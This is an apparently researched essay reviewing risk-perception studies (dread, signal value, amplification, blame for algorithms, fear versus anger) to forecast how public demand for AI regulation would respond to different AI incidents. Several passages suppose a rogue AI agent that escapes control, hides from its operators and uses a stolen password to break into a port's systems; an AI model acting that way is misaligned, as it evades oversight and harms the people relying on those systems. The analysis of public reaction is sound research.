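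| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings averaged | 92% to 96% | 10% and 30% |
| Ratings not averaged | 27% to 98%, median 69% | 14% to 46%, average 29% |

The percentages are shares of the variation in perceived risk. The left-hand column comes from a 1988 experiment by Nancy Kraus and Paul Slovic, in which 96 people judged 32 hazards. When Kraus and Slovic averaged the ratings, seven qualities accounted for at least 92% of the variation between hazards. When they analysed each person separately, the median share was still 69%, far above the figures that Sjöberg and others found when comparing people.

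The top right-hand cell comes from a study by Barnett and Breakwell that averaged each person's ratings over eight voluntary hazards and, separately, over eight involuntary ones, then compared people. Despite the averaging, the fit was poor (10% for voluntary hazards and 30% for involuntary ones). The bottom right-hand cell comes from Gardner and Gould.

The 69% probably overstates the support for the theory. Kraus and Slovic didn't name the hazards. They described each one only by its type of technology and the seven qualities, so participants had little else to base a judgment on. Seven predictors would also account for about 23% of the variation in 32 ratings, on average, even if the ratings were random. Correcting for this in the usual way reduces the 69% to about 60%.

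Claire Marris and colleagues found a larger drop in a study of 13 named hazards. The typical correlation between perceived risk and a single quality was 0.53 with averaged ratings and 0.28 when they analysed each person separately. Willis and colleagues' second study, in which 30 people rated 34 environmental hazards, also found that the factors explained less for individuals, but the drop was much smaller than critics had often reported. That study covered overall risk, ecological risk and acceptability, so it does not show whether the same is true of demand for regulation.

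Some drop is inevitable because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose that each person's rating is the hazard's true average plus a random personal error, and that the variance of the errors is three times the variance between hazards. If the true correlation between dread and demand is 0.8, one person's ratings will show a correlation of about 0.2, while the averages of 75 people's ratings will show about 0.77. Here averaging brings the result closer to the truth. But if the "errors" are real disagreements, as between Ben and Carl, averaging hides them and makes dread and demand look more closely linked than they are for individual people.

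The correlations also depend on who participates. In Slovic and colleagues' reanalysis of individual ratings, the correlation between dread and the perceived risk of nuclear power was 0.24. Willis and colleagues report that it was 0.44 in Gardner and colleagues' more varied 1982 sample. For catastrophic potential, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.63, respectively. Dread therefore helps explain who is worried about nuclear power when opinions vary enough.

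Sjöberg was right that we can infer little about individuals from the well-known correlations. His claim that averaging explains most of the fit is less convincing, because much of the fit remains when researchers compare how each person rates different hazards. Dread may therefore still help in comparing AI incidents, but the correlations across people are weak, so we can't assume that the most frightened people will ask for the strictest rules.

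### Whether dread explains anything

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg also argued that dread explains little when it is measured properly, that novelty matters little, and that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in people's attitudes to policy unexplained. Many studies had replicated the original findings, but he gave this little weight because nearly all of them had used the same method, which he considered misleading.

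The standard question about gut-level dread asks how "people" feel about a risk, so participants may report what they think others feel. The dread factor also covers likely fatality, so a hazard can score high either because it frightens people or because they calmly judge that it could kill them.

Dread may also partly restate perceived risk. *Rating the Risks* reports that the risk judgments of the students and the League of Women Voters could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. But someone who rates a hazard as dreadful, deadly and likely to kill thousands has more or less said that it is risky. If these answers all express the same opinion, predicting one from the others explains little.

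Gregory and Mendelsohn provide the best evidence that dread and perceived risk differ. The table shows most of the coefficients from their shorter regressions, which left out newness, involuntariness and fairness. Each coefficient is how many standard deviations dread or perceived risk changes when one quality rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

| Quality of the hazard | Effect on dread | Effect on perceived risk |
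|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Personal pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |

Expected deaths clearly raised perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread. Catastrophic potential raised dread, but its small negative effect on perceived risk was not statistically significant. The two ratings therefore measure at least partly different opinions, and people can see a hazard such as smoking as very risky without dreading it much.

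However, both ratings fell when people thought a hazard brought pleasure or economic benefits. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people partly subtract benefits when they rate risks, even when asked only about harm. This gives some support to the suspicion that ratings reflect whether people generally like or dislike the hazard. For example, someone may give AI a lower dread score because they find chatbots useful.

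Sjöberg thought the standard scales also missed some important reasons for disliking a technology. In two later studies, on nuclear waste and on a Chernobyl-like accident, he added a factor for unnatural and immoral risk. According to Willis and colleagues, his four factors still accounted for only 28% and 20% of the variation in perceived risk, respectively. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) called the element missing from the standard scales "Tampering with Nature" and considered it important in whether people accept a technology.

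In *Risk Perception* (1998), an earlier review of research on nuclear waste, Sjöberg concluded that most theories had only low or modest success in explaining perceived risk, and did even worse at explaining whether people found a risk acceptable. That is a problem for forecasting demand for regulation, which is closer to acceptability than to perceived risk. Sjöberg thought attitudes and moral values were crucial. If so, two AI incidents with equal dread scores could lead to different demands because one offended people's moral values more.

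### Risk or severity

Slovic and Sjöberg also disagreed over whether perceived risk predicts demand at all. Sjöberg (1999) found that demand follows the severity of the consequences, while perceived risk mostly follows the probability of harm. Slovic (1999) replied in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?* that this conflicted with many earlier studies, which had found that both probability and severity influence what people do to protect themselves, and that perceived risk strongly predicts the desire to reduce risk. He blamed the conflict on peculiarities in the design of Sjöberg's research.

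Sjöberg (2000), in *Consequences matter, 'risk' is marginal*, answered that most of Slovic's references were misleading or irrelevant. He also presented two new studies that distinguished the riskiness of an activity from the risk of an unwanted outcome. The distinction matters because "risk" is ambiguous. A person asked about the riskiness of skiing may think of broken legs and avalanches, but may think only of likelihood when asked about the risk of breaking a leg while skiing.

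Slovic and colleagues' data support him on the narrower point. Besides the correlation of 0.81 across hazards, they found that people who thought a hazard was riskier than others did usually wanted more done about it. The correlation across people averaged 0.43 and was below 0.20 for only two of the 30 hazards. It was 0.48 even for bicycles, which few people dread.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of hazards. The psychometric surveys asked about the risk of dying, so the type of harm was the same for every hazard. Sjöberg's list also included trivial harms such as colds, which are very likely but which few people want the government to prevent. Including such harms is bound to weaken the correlation between perceived risk and demand for regulation.

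The harms from AI incidents vary about as widely as those on Sjöberg's list. A cyberattack may leak some email addresses or shut down a hospital, and a terrorist attack may kill many people. Expected severity and dread will often give the same forecast of demand for regulation, because the dread factor includes fatal and catastrophic consequences. The forecasts differ when something frightens people without seeming likely to do severe harm, as an AI agent that hides from its operators might. An emotional reading of dread then predicts strong demand, while Sjöberg's account predicts much weaker demand.

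### Standing hazards and single events

All these correlations compare standing hazards at a single point in time. They can show that people want stricter rules for nuclear reactors than for bicycles, but not how demand changes in the weeks after a reactor accident. Suppose that $\beta_1$ is 20 and a rogue-agent incident raises dread of AI by half a standard deviation. Multiplying the two predicts a 10-point rise in demand for regulation, but only if demand rises as much with dread of a single hazard over time as it does from one hazard to another. This assumption could fail because people who already wanted the strictest possible rules can't ask for stricter ones. Others might want new rules without becoming more frightened, because the incident convinced them that the developer was careless.

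The equation also gives only one prediction per hazard. If AI is a single hazard on the map, then a gas attack planned with a chatbot, a break-in by a stray agent and a ransom attack on a hospital all have the same dread score and the same predicted demand for regulation. Slovic and colleagues recognised the same problem with railways, which were one dot on their map even though railway accidents vary in type (collisions, derailments or fires), cause (mechanical failure, operator error or a mudslide) and result (deaths or only damaged property). They left open whether ratings of different railway accidents would produce the same factors, and whether those factors would predict how serious each accident seemed.

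Researchers could avoid this problem by treating each kind of AI incident as a separate hazard and asking people to rate all three. The older data are of little use for predicting the results. Gregory and Mendelsohn removed terrorism and warfare from their list because these are inherently dangerous and outside what risk managers normally deal with. They also couldn't test the effects of outrage, trust or blame because the original surveys hadn't asked about them.

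## Why one incident moves opinion more than another

A single incident changes what people ask for only if they hear about it, take it as a sign of more to come, and decide who or what caused it. They must also want a response that concerns AI. A gas attack planned with a chatbot might horrify a whole country but produce little demand for rules on chatbots if everybody blames the attackers.

### What an accident suggests about the next one

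Signal value is how much an incident tells people about the chance of similar or worse incidents to come. The idea featured in an argument about how to count deaths. A common view was that one accident with 100 deaths harms society more than 100 accidents with one death each. Most proposals for modelling this made an accident's social cost depend on

$$N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of deaths and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight large accidents get. If $\alpha$ is 2, one accident that kills 100 people costs 100², or 10,000 units, while 100 accidents that kill one person each cost 100 units in total. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that there was too little justification for any formula based on the number of deaths, partly because accidents also act as signals.

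The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radiation that Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged unlikely to kill anyone. With no deaths, the formula gives a cost of zero whatever the value of $\alpha$. Yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. It devastated the company that owned the plant, and brought stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand railways.

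A small invented calculation shows why understanding matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that developers control their AI agents badly. If they do, the chance of a serious break-in by an agent in any year is 80%. If they control them well, it is 5%. Overall, this person expects a break-in next year with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. Then one happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that developers control their agents badly rises to

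$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.8$$

and the chance of another break-in the following year rises to 65%. Now suppose the same person knows from long records that a serious train crash happens in about one year in five. After a crash, the estimate for next year is still about 20%. The two accidents seemed equally likely beforehand and may have done equal damage, but only the break-in taught this person much. Unfamiliarity could therefore matter a good deal after an incident, even though it seems to add little to how risky people think a standing hazard is.

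People rarely do this arithmetic. What they learn from an accident also depends on how it happened. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that a small accident causes great concern when people take it to mean that nobody understands the risk, can control it or is managing it competently. If the agent in the port got its password because an employee had posted it on a public website, people might conclude that the employee was careless and learn little about AI.

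### How the warning grows or fades

Most people hear about an accident from the news or from each other, so they react to an account that others have shaped. Kasperson and colleagues compared this process to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. The people and organisations that pass information on, which they called "amplification stations", include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station ignores some of what it receives, interprets the rest and sends out a new message.

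For example, a security firm might report that an AI agent used a stolen password to move eleven ships down a port's queue. A newspaper leaves out the password and runs the headline "AI seizes port". A dockworkers' union then adds that the port company had replaced its schedulers with software a month earlier. A reader abroad may hear only that AI took over a port after a company fired its staff.

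Four features of the information people receive about an incident may affect how much it moves opinion. The first is volume. Even when coverage is accurate, repeated stories draw attention away from other problems and remind people of earlier failures. Balanced coverage may not help much, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The second is public dispute between experts, which tends to increase concern about a hazard people already fear because it raises doubts about whether anyone understands it. The third is drama. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days increased fear around the world. The fourth is symbolism. Many people associate nuclear energy with mushroom clouds, and films about murderous robots may have given AI similar images.

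Attempts to reassure people can have the opposite effect. In one of Kasperson and colleagues' examples, regulators say that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks, and the public concludes that the regulators don't care about the people who will be harmed. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something. An AI company could face the first reaction if it calls a break-in minor, and the second if a safety researcher leaves the same week.

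Signals can also weaken. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented dangers in the 1980s but drew relatively little public interest.

Some experimental evidence supports amplification. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the sense of risk grew as the message travelled. But the framework is weak at forecasting, because it can explain a strong reaction by amplification and a weak one by dampening. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict specific public responses. The framework gives reasons why two similar break-ins could produce very different levels of alarm, but it doesn't rank the three AI incidents.

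### Intended harm seems worse

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske studied how intent affects people's view of damage. One experiment had 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. They read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the staff would work harder for future profits. The second group thought the cut did more damage to employees and their families, although the amount was the same.

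Ames and Fiske then tried a task with a correct answer. Participants read about a town with a water shortage, then estimated the total of a series of losses that appeared quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who blamed a drought were accurate to within about $100, whereas those who read that a man had diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200. The error remained when people were paid to be accurate and when they had a separate space to say how much the man should pay as punishment. In the statistical analysis, the wish to blame someone fully accounted for the effect.

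Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from judging intentional harms as more severe than comparable accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, and found this tendency in all three groups. The groups rated intentional harms similarly, but the judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than people without legal training did, so the gap between the two kinds of harm was wider among the legal professionals.

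These results complicate the comparison of three AI incidents with equal damage. If a gang and a stray agent each lock the same hospital records for the same number of days, people will probably think the gang did more harm. Perceived harm would probably increase by the same amount if terrorists locked the records.

However, people who see an incident as more harmful won't necessarily demand more regulation of AI. A culprit gives them someone to catch and punish, which may draw blame away from the technology and its developer. Ames and Fiske's experiments didn't test this, because their stories included no technology that could share the blame.

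### When a machine causes the harm

Blame for one product can spread to others. Kasperson and colleagues describe how Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25% across all producers. Blame for an incident involving one AI system may similarly spread to others.

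*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations in Kentucky. Other studies used different benefits and groups of people. The table shows the average ratings from four of the studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to go wrong) to 7 (likely).

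| Task | Participants | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for benefit fraud | 202 people in technology fields | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The differences are moderate, at about half a point, but very consistent. In the study of unemployment benefits, all participants also read that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, so different guesses about normal error rates are unlikely to explain the result. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low.

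Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much alike but see other humans as individuals. In the same study, participants rated the similarity of the algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of the people at 4.46, and this difference accounted for most of the effect. In another study, some participants read that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. They gave a second algorithm a rating of 4.64, close to the 4.45 they gave a second person. Participants who didn't read that description gave the algorithm 5.28 and the person 4.39. The description was rather heavy-handed, though, since it told people outright that the algorithms were too different to group together.

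Human oversight also removed the effect. The expected chance of error was 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone but 4.30 for one that only assisted a human decision-maker. That drop may simply reflect the chance that a person checking the algorithm's work would catch its mistakes, rather than the way people categorise machines.

If people generalize from AI incidents as they did from failures in state benefit systems, a break-in by one company's agent will make them distrust other companies' agents. That inference may be more reasonable for AI agents, because many AI products run on models from the same few developers. But Longoni and colleagues measured expected errors and, in some studies, willingness to apply for benefits, so their results do not show that distrust leads to demand for regulation.

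People may also misjudge a system's abilities from a single incident. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which participants assumed that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do. They read too much into AI failures on tasks people find easy and AI successes on tasks people find hard. A break-in that would take a skilled hacker weeks could therefore convince people that an agent can do almost anything, while a silly mistake could convince them that it is useless.

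### Blame for machines and blame for people

Being angry about one failure is different from expecting more of them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe eight studies that used a story in which either a person or an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring. They based the story on a real system that Amazon developed and then scrapped. In the first study, 240 American participants read about a personnel specialist or an algorithm that scored job applicants from one to five stars. Later studies included a sample from the United Kingdom and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

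People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less likely to think prejudice motivated it. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or think it legally liable. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. The Norwegian workers who said they knew more about AI were even less outraged. Outrage rose when the programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, so the reputation of the people behind a system seems to matter. If the same holds for AI agents, a break-in would cause more anger when the public already thinks the developer is reckless.

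The explanation is less secure than it appears from the number of studies. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite result from four studies with 1,252 participants. People thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who committed the same discriminatory act. If so, a lack of perceived prejudice can't explain why people are less outraged at algorithms. The conflict is hard to attribute to rival research groups, because Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects.

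Research on cars points more consistently towards harsh judgments of machines. In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent found across four studies that people in China and South Korea wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Even when the two were equally safe, people found the risk of the self-driving vehicle less acceptable. Lower trust explained this difference but stronger negative feelings did not, although they helped explain some other responses. This is hard to reconcile with an account based on dread, since fear or disgust did not lead people to demand the higher standard.

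Several studies also examined blame after a crash. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that when a car drives itself under human supervision, people tended to blame the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver, who could have taken over. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4 crash scenarios from earlier studies in the United States and China. As with the human participants, its answers put more blame on machine drivers than on human drivers for identical harm, perhaps because it had learned the bias from human writing.

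The hiring and driving results may conflict partly because they involve different types of harm. In the same scenarios, people tend to judge machines more harshly than humans for physical harm, and humans more harshly for unfairness. Beliefs about intention mostly explain why people judge unfair humans more harshly, but not why they judge machines that hurt people more harshly. Expectations about ability also matter. In one set of six traffic scenarios, people blamed the automated vehicle more in five and the human driver much more in the sixth. A follow-up traced the exception to how easily the human could have foreseen the incident.

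An AI agent that leaks data might therefore cause less outrage than an employee who does the same, while an agent that shuts down a ventilator might cause more. None of these experiments involved a person deliberately using a machine to do harm, so they are more useful for predicting the reaction to a rogue-agent incident than the reaction to terrorist misuse or an AI-enabled cyberattack, where people must divide the blame between a criminal and a tool.

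### Fear and anger

Blame also affects which emotion people feel. In the theory behind much of this research, anger tends to come with certainty about who is responsible, and fear with uncertainty and a lack of control. "Alarm" can mean either emotion, but anger and fear have different effects.

In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) report an experiment with a national sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. About two months after the September 11 attacks, they asked some participants to write about what made them afraid and others about what made them angry, then showed each group news coverage chosen to strengthen that emotion. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, whereas anger lowered both. Emotions that people already felt followed the same pattern. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than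 women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of the gap.

Anger also made people more punitive, for example by increasing support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for conciliatory policies and broad precautions. So an angry person may see less risk and still want harsh action, which is another reason not to measure demand for regulation by perceived risk.

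If the same pattern holds for AI, a ransom attack on a hospital would mainly cause anger, and people would want the gang caught. A stray AI agent with no obvious culprit would cause more fear and more support for precautions, such as tests before release. If the public decided that the developer had been careless, however, the reaction could shift to anger at the company and demands for fines or bans. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because it concerned a single, very deadly attack and none of the policies was about restricting a technology.

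### Less AI or more AI

Even people who blame AI may disagree about the remedy. After a cyberattack carried out with AI, one person may want to stop companies from releasing such capable systems, while another may want hospitals to have the same systems to defend themselves. The dread factor was built to measure how alarming a hazard is, so a dread rating doesn't show which remedy a person wants.

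Some advocates of a halt to AI development tried to include this in a checklist they published in 2026. They were assessing possible "warning shots", meaning harmful events that could persuade society to act before AI does something far worse. Five of their criteria concern how people react to an event:

- It is visceral, so it makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden, so people experience it as a single moment.
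- It is unexpected enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- People attribute it to AI.
- It produces a backlash against AI development, rather than enthusiasm for more of it.

They also asked whether an event was likely, whether it would come early enough and whether a suitable policy would be ready. They then rated each kind of event as pass, uncertain or fail on most of these points.

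An engineered pandemic rated high on the shock criteria but low on attribution and backlash. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and tracing a virus to someone's conversations with a chatbot would be even harder. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop treatments. The same could happen after a smaller terrorist attack, although investigators would have a better chance of finding the attackers and their computers.

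The results for cyberattacks on essential services were mixed. The advocates compared the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The Colonial attack never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it led to fuel shortages, panic buying and queues at petrol stations. The attack in Ukraine cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. Visible disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication, though two cases in different countries are weak evidence. The advocates also doubted that another cyberattack would surprise many people, and thought any backlash would probably turn into demand for AI defences. If a hostile state were responsible, people might direct most of their anger at that state.

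They left rogue AI for later work. Such an incident should be easy to attribute to AI, because there is no human attacker to blame instead. Adding more agents is also a less obvious remedy when an agent has escaped control. How visceral the incident felt would depend on what the agent did. Putting a few ships in the wrong order would provoke a much weaker reaction than poisoning a railway station.

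Much of the checklist overlaps with the older research. "Visceral" is close to gut-level dread, and "unexpected" is close to signal value. The main disagreement is over how the ingredients combine. In the regression for demand, a high score for dread can make up for a low score on something else. In the checklist, an event has to pass on every point. The difference can be large, as some invented scores from 0 to 1 show:

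| Criterion | Gas attack planned with a chatbot | Break-in by a stray agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sudden | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Unexpected | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Attributed to AI | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Averaging the scores makes the two incidents equal. Multiplying them, which is a simple way to require every factor, gives the break-in a much higher score. An experiment could test this by describing the same attack to all participants, varying how much the AI system contributed, and asking what they want done about AI. If dread can make up for weak attribution, the more horrifying attack should increase demand for AI regulation even when the chatbot did little.

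The checklist is right to include attribution, since people are unlikely to demand rules for a technology they don't connect with the harm. Its other additions, backlash and surprise, are less convincing. Backlash is nearly the outcome the list is supposed to predict, so including it explains little. Requiring surprise is too simple. In the earlier calculation, a person who thought there was a 20% chance that AI agents were badly controlled moved to 80% after a break-in. Someone who began at 1% would move only to about 14%, and someone who began at 99% could hardly move. By this reasoning, an incident most affects people who were already somewhat suspicious. Kasperson and colleagues likewise thought that heavy coverage could mobilise fears people already held.

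The advocates also set a higher standard than a study of public opinion needs. They wanted events that would lead to effective restraints on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). An incident could fall short of that standard and still persuade many people to support licensing or safety tests. People can also want both stricter rules for developers and better AI defences for hospitals. A poll that makes them choose between the two would understate the demand for each.

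## How the public rates AI, and what that predicts for each incident

Several surveys have asked people to rate AI on questions like those researchers once asked about nuclear power and bicycles. Many people find AI unfamiliar but not especially dreadful. These surveys cover AI in general, or related hazards such as malware, rather than the three kinds of AI incident, so predicting the reaction to each incident takes some guesswork. Different guesses can change how the incidents rank.

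### How AI ranked before ChatGPT

In 2018, Americans saw AI as one of the less worrying global risks. In a survey of 2,000 adults, each person rated the likelihood and impact of some risks from a list of 15. The table shows four of the average ratings, where higher numbers mean larger impacts.

| Risk | Perceived likelihood | Perceived impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
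| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood rating among the 15 risks, and only the failure to address climate change had a lower impact rating. Cyberattacks scored higher than terrorist attacks on both measures. This counts against the expectation that terrorism causes the most alarm, although "impact" can include economic damage as well as deaths.

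Respondents to the same survey also rated how important it was to manage 13 problems that AI might cause. Critical failures of AI systems ranked last (2.47), and cyberattacks ranked second (2.59). The gap is small, but the ratings don't suggest that Americans in 2018 were especially worried about AI going wrong by itself.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a much larger set of ratings that covers 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In an online survey, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe about 100 of the items were. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 items on nine scales like those of the 1978 survey. They finished in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the norms are a baseline for AI rather than a guide to current opinion.

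Dread and unfamiliarity did not form two clearly separate dimensions across so many items. Hussain and colleagues used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis. The first component reflected gut-level dread and likely fatality, and it correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Some unfamiliarity scales, including newness, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a less distinct dimension than the older maps of 30 or 81 hazards suggested.

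The nine scales still accounted for 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk among items the model had not seen. Adding data on which words people associate with each item raised this to 91.0%. The scales had missed how common the words were and some of their emotional associations.

Each item in the norms is one or two words long, so someone rating "artificial intelligence" might imagine a chatbot, a killer robot or a spam filter. Even a precise average for AI would be little help in predicting whether people dread a stray AI agent more than a criminal using AI.

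### Unfamiliar but only moderately dreaded

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful ratings for comparing AI with cyberattacks. In April 2025, 300 workers in Italy, about half of them in the IT sector, rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk. They then rated the hazards on nine narrower scales, which the researchers averaged into scores for dread and unfamiliarity.

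| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards, but its dread score was close to their average of 4.35. Malware scored higher on dread and much higher on perceived risk. Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the "high-dread" part of their map, though its dread score is only 0.39 above the midpoint of the scale.

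Across the seven hazards, average perceived risk has a correlation of 0.75 with average dread and −0.56 with average unfamiliarity. Seven hazards are too few for much confidence in either figure, but comparing participants gives a similar result. Those who dreaded generative AI more tended to think it riskier (a correlation of 0.47, the highest of the seven hazards), while how unfamiliar they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliarity adds little to perceived risk.

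The comparison with malware is flawed, however, because participants were comparing a general tool with a kind of attack. The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or videos, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. An AI agent that steals passwords by itself might well frighten people more than ChatGPT does.

The dread score also combines how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people are exposed, how terrifying the risk is, whether it can be fatal and whether exposure is involuntary, so it can't show how much of the dread of malware is gut feeling. The sample, which consists of online participants and includes many IT workers, doesn't represent the Italian public.

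### How much the benefits count

People also judge AI by what they expect to gain from it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 of 71 one-line scenarios, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The averages below are on a scale from −100 to 100.

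| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Positive or negative overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Compared with the experts, the public expected more risk and less benefit from AI, and thought humans were more likely to lose control of it. A rogue-agent incident might therefore confirm what many people already half expected.

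Brauner and colleagues then used perceived risk and benefit to predict the overall rating. Among the public, the rating was 3.6 points lower for each 10-point increase in perceived risk and 7.0 points higher for each 10-point increase in perceived benefit. The experts gave risk about half as much weight (2.0 points) and benefit slightly less weight (6.2 points) than the public did.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that perceived risk and benefit accounted for 82% of the variation between people in how positively they rated AI, and 96.4% of the variation between the 71 scenarios. How likely a scenario seemed had no significant effect on how positively people rated it. Sjöberg had similarly found that demand for risk reduction depends more on consequences than on probability.

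These results suggest that an incident could make AI seem more dangerous without turning people against it, provided they still find it useful. But the public's ratings of risk and benefit had a stronger negative correlation (−0.64) than the experts' (−0.30). Many people may have one general opinion of AI that influences both ratings, so a frightening incident could also make AI seem less useful.

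The German surveys are of limited use for a forecast based on dread because they measured neither dread nor unfamiliarity. They also asked respondents whether a development would be good or bad, not whether government should restrict it.

### From perceived risk to support for regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey that measured support for restrictions directly. It covered 1,099 American adults in mid-2023, before most of the public had heard of AI agents. The survey measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI could harm people in the US and that it was likely to cause human extinction. Other statements measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans.

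The riskier people thought AI was, the more they supported slowing it (a correlation of 0.60) and bans (0.64). Both correlations are stronger than the average of 0.43 that Slovic and colleagues found across 30 older hazards, but the American survey combined several questions into each measure, which reduces noise and tends to raise correlations.

The link remained after Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust, demographics, politics and exposure to AI. The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when each attitude rose by one standard deviation and everything else stayed fixed.

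| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Each extra point of perceived risk on the seven-point scale was associated with about half a point more support for slowing AI and 0.6 points more for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for bans. Trust had smaller effects, but news of a careless developer could still increase demand for regulation by reducing trust in AI companies.

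The survey can't show that perceived risk causes support for restrictions. It measured both at the same time, mostly through agreement with statements, so people who tend to agree with everything could inflate the correlation.

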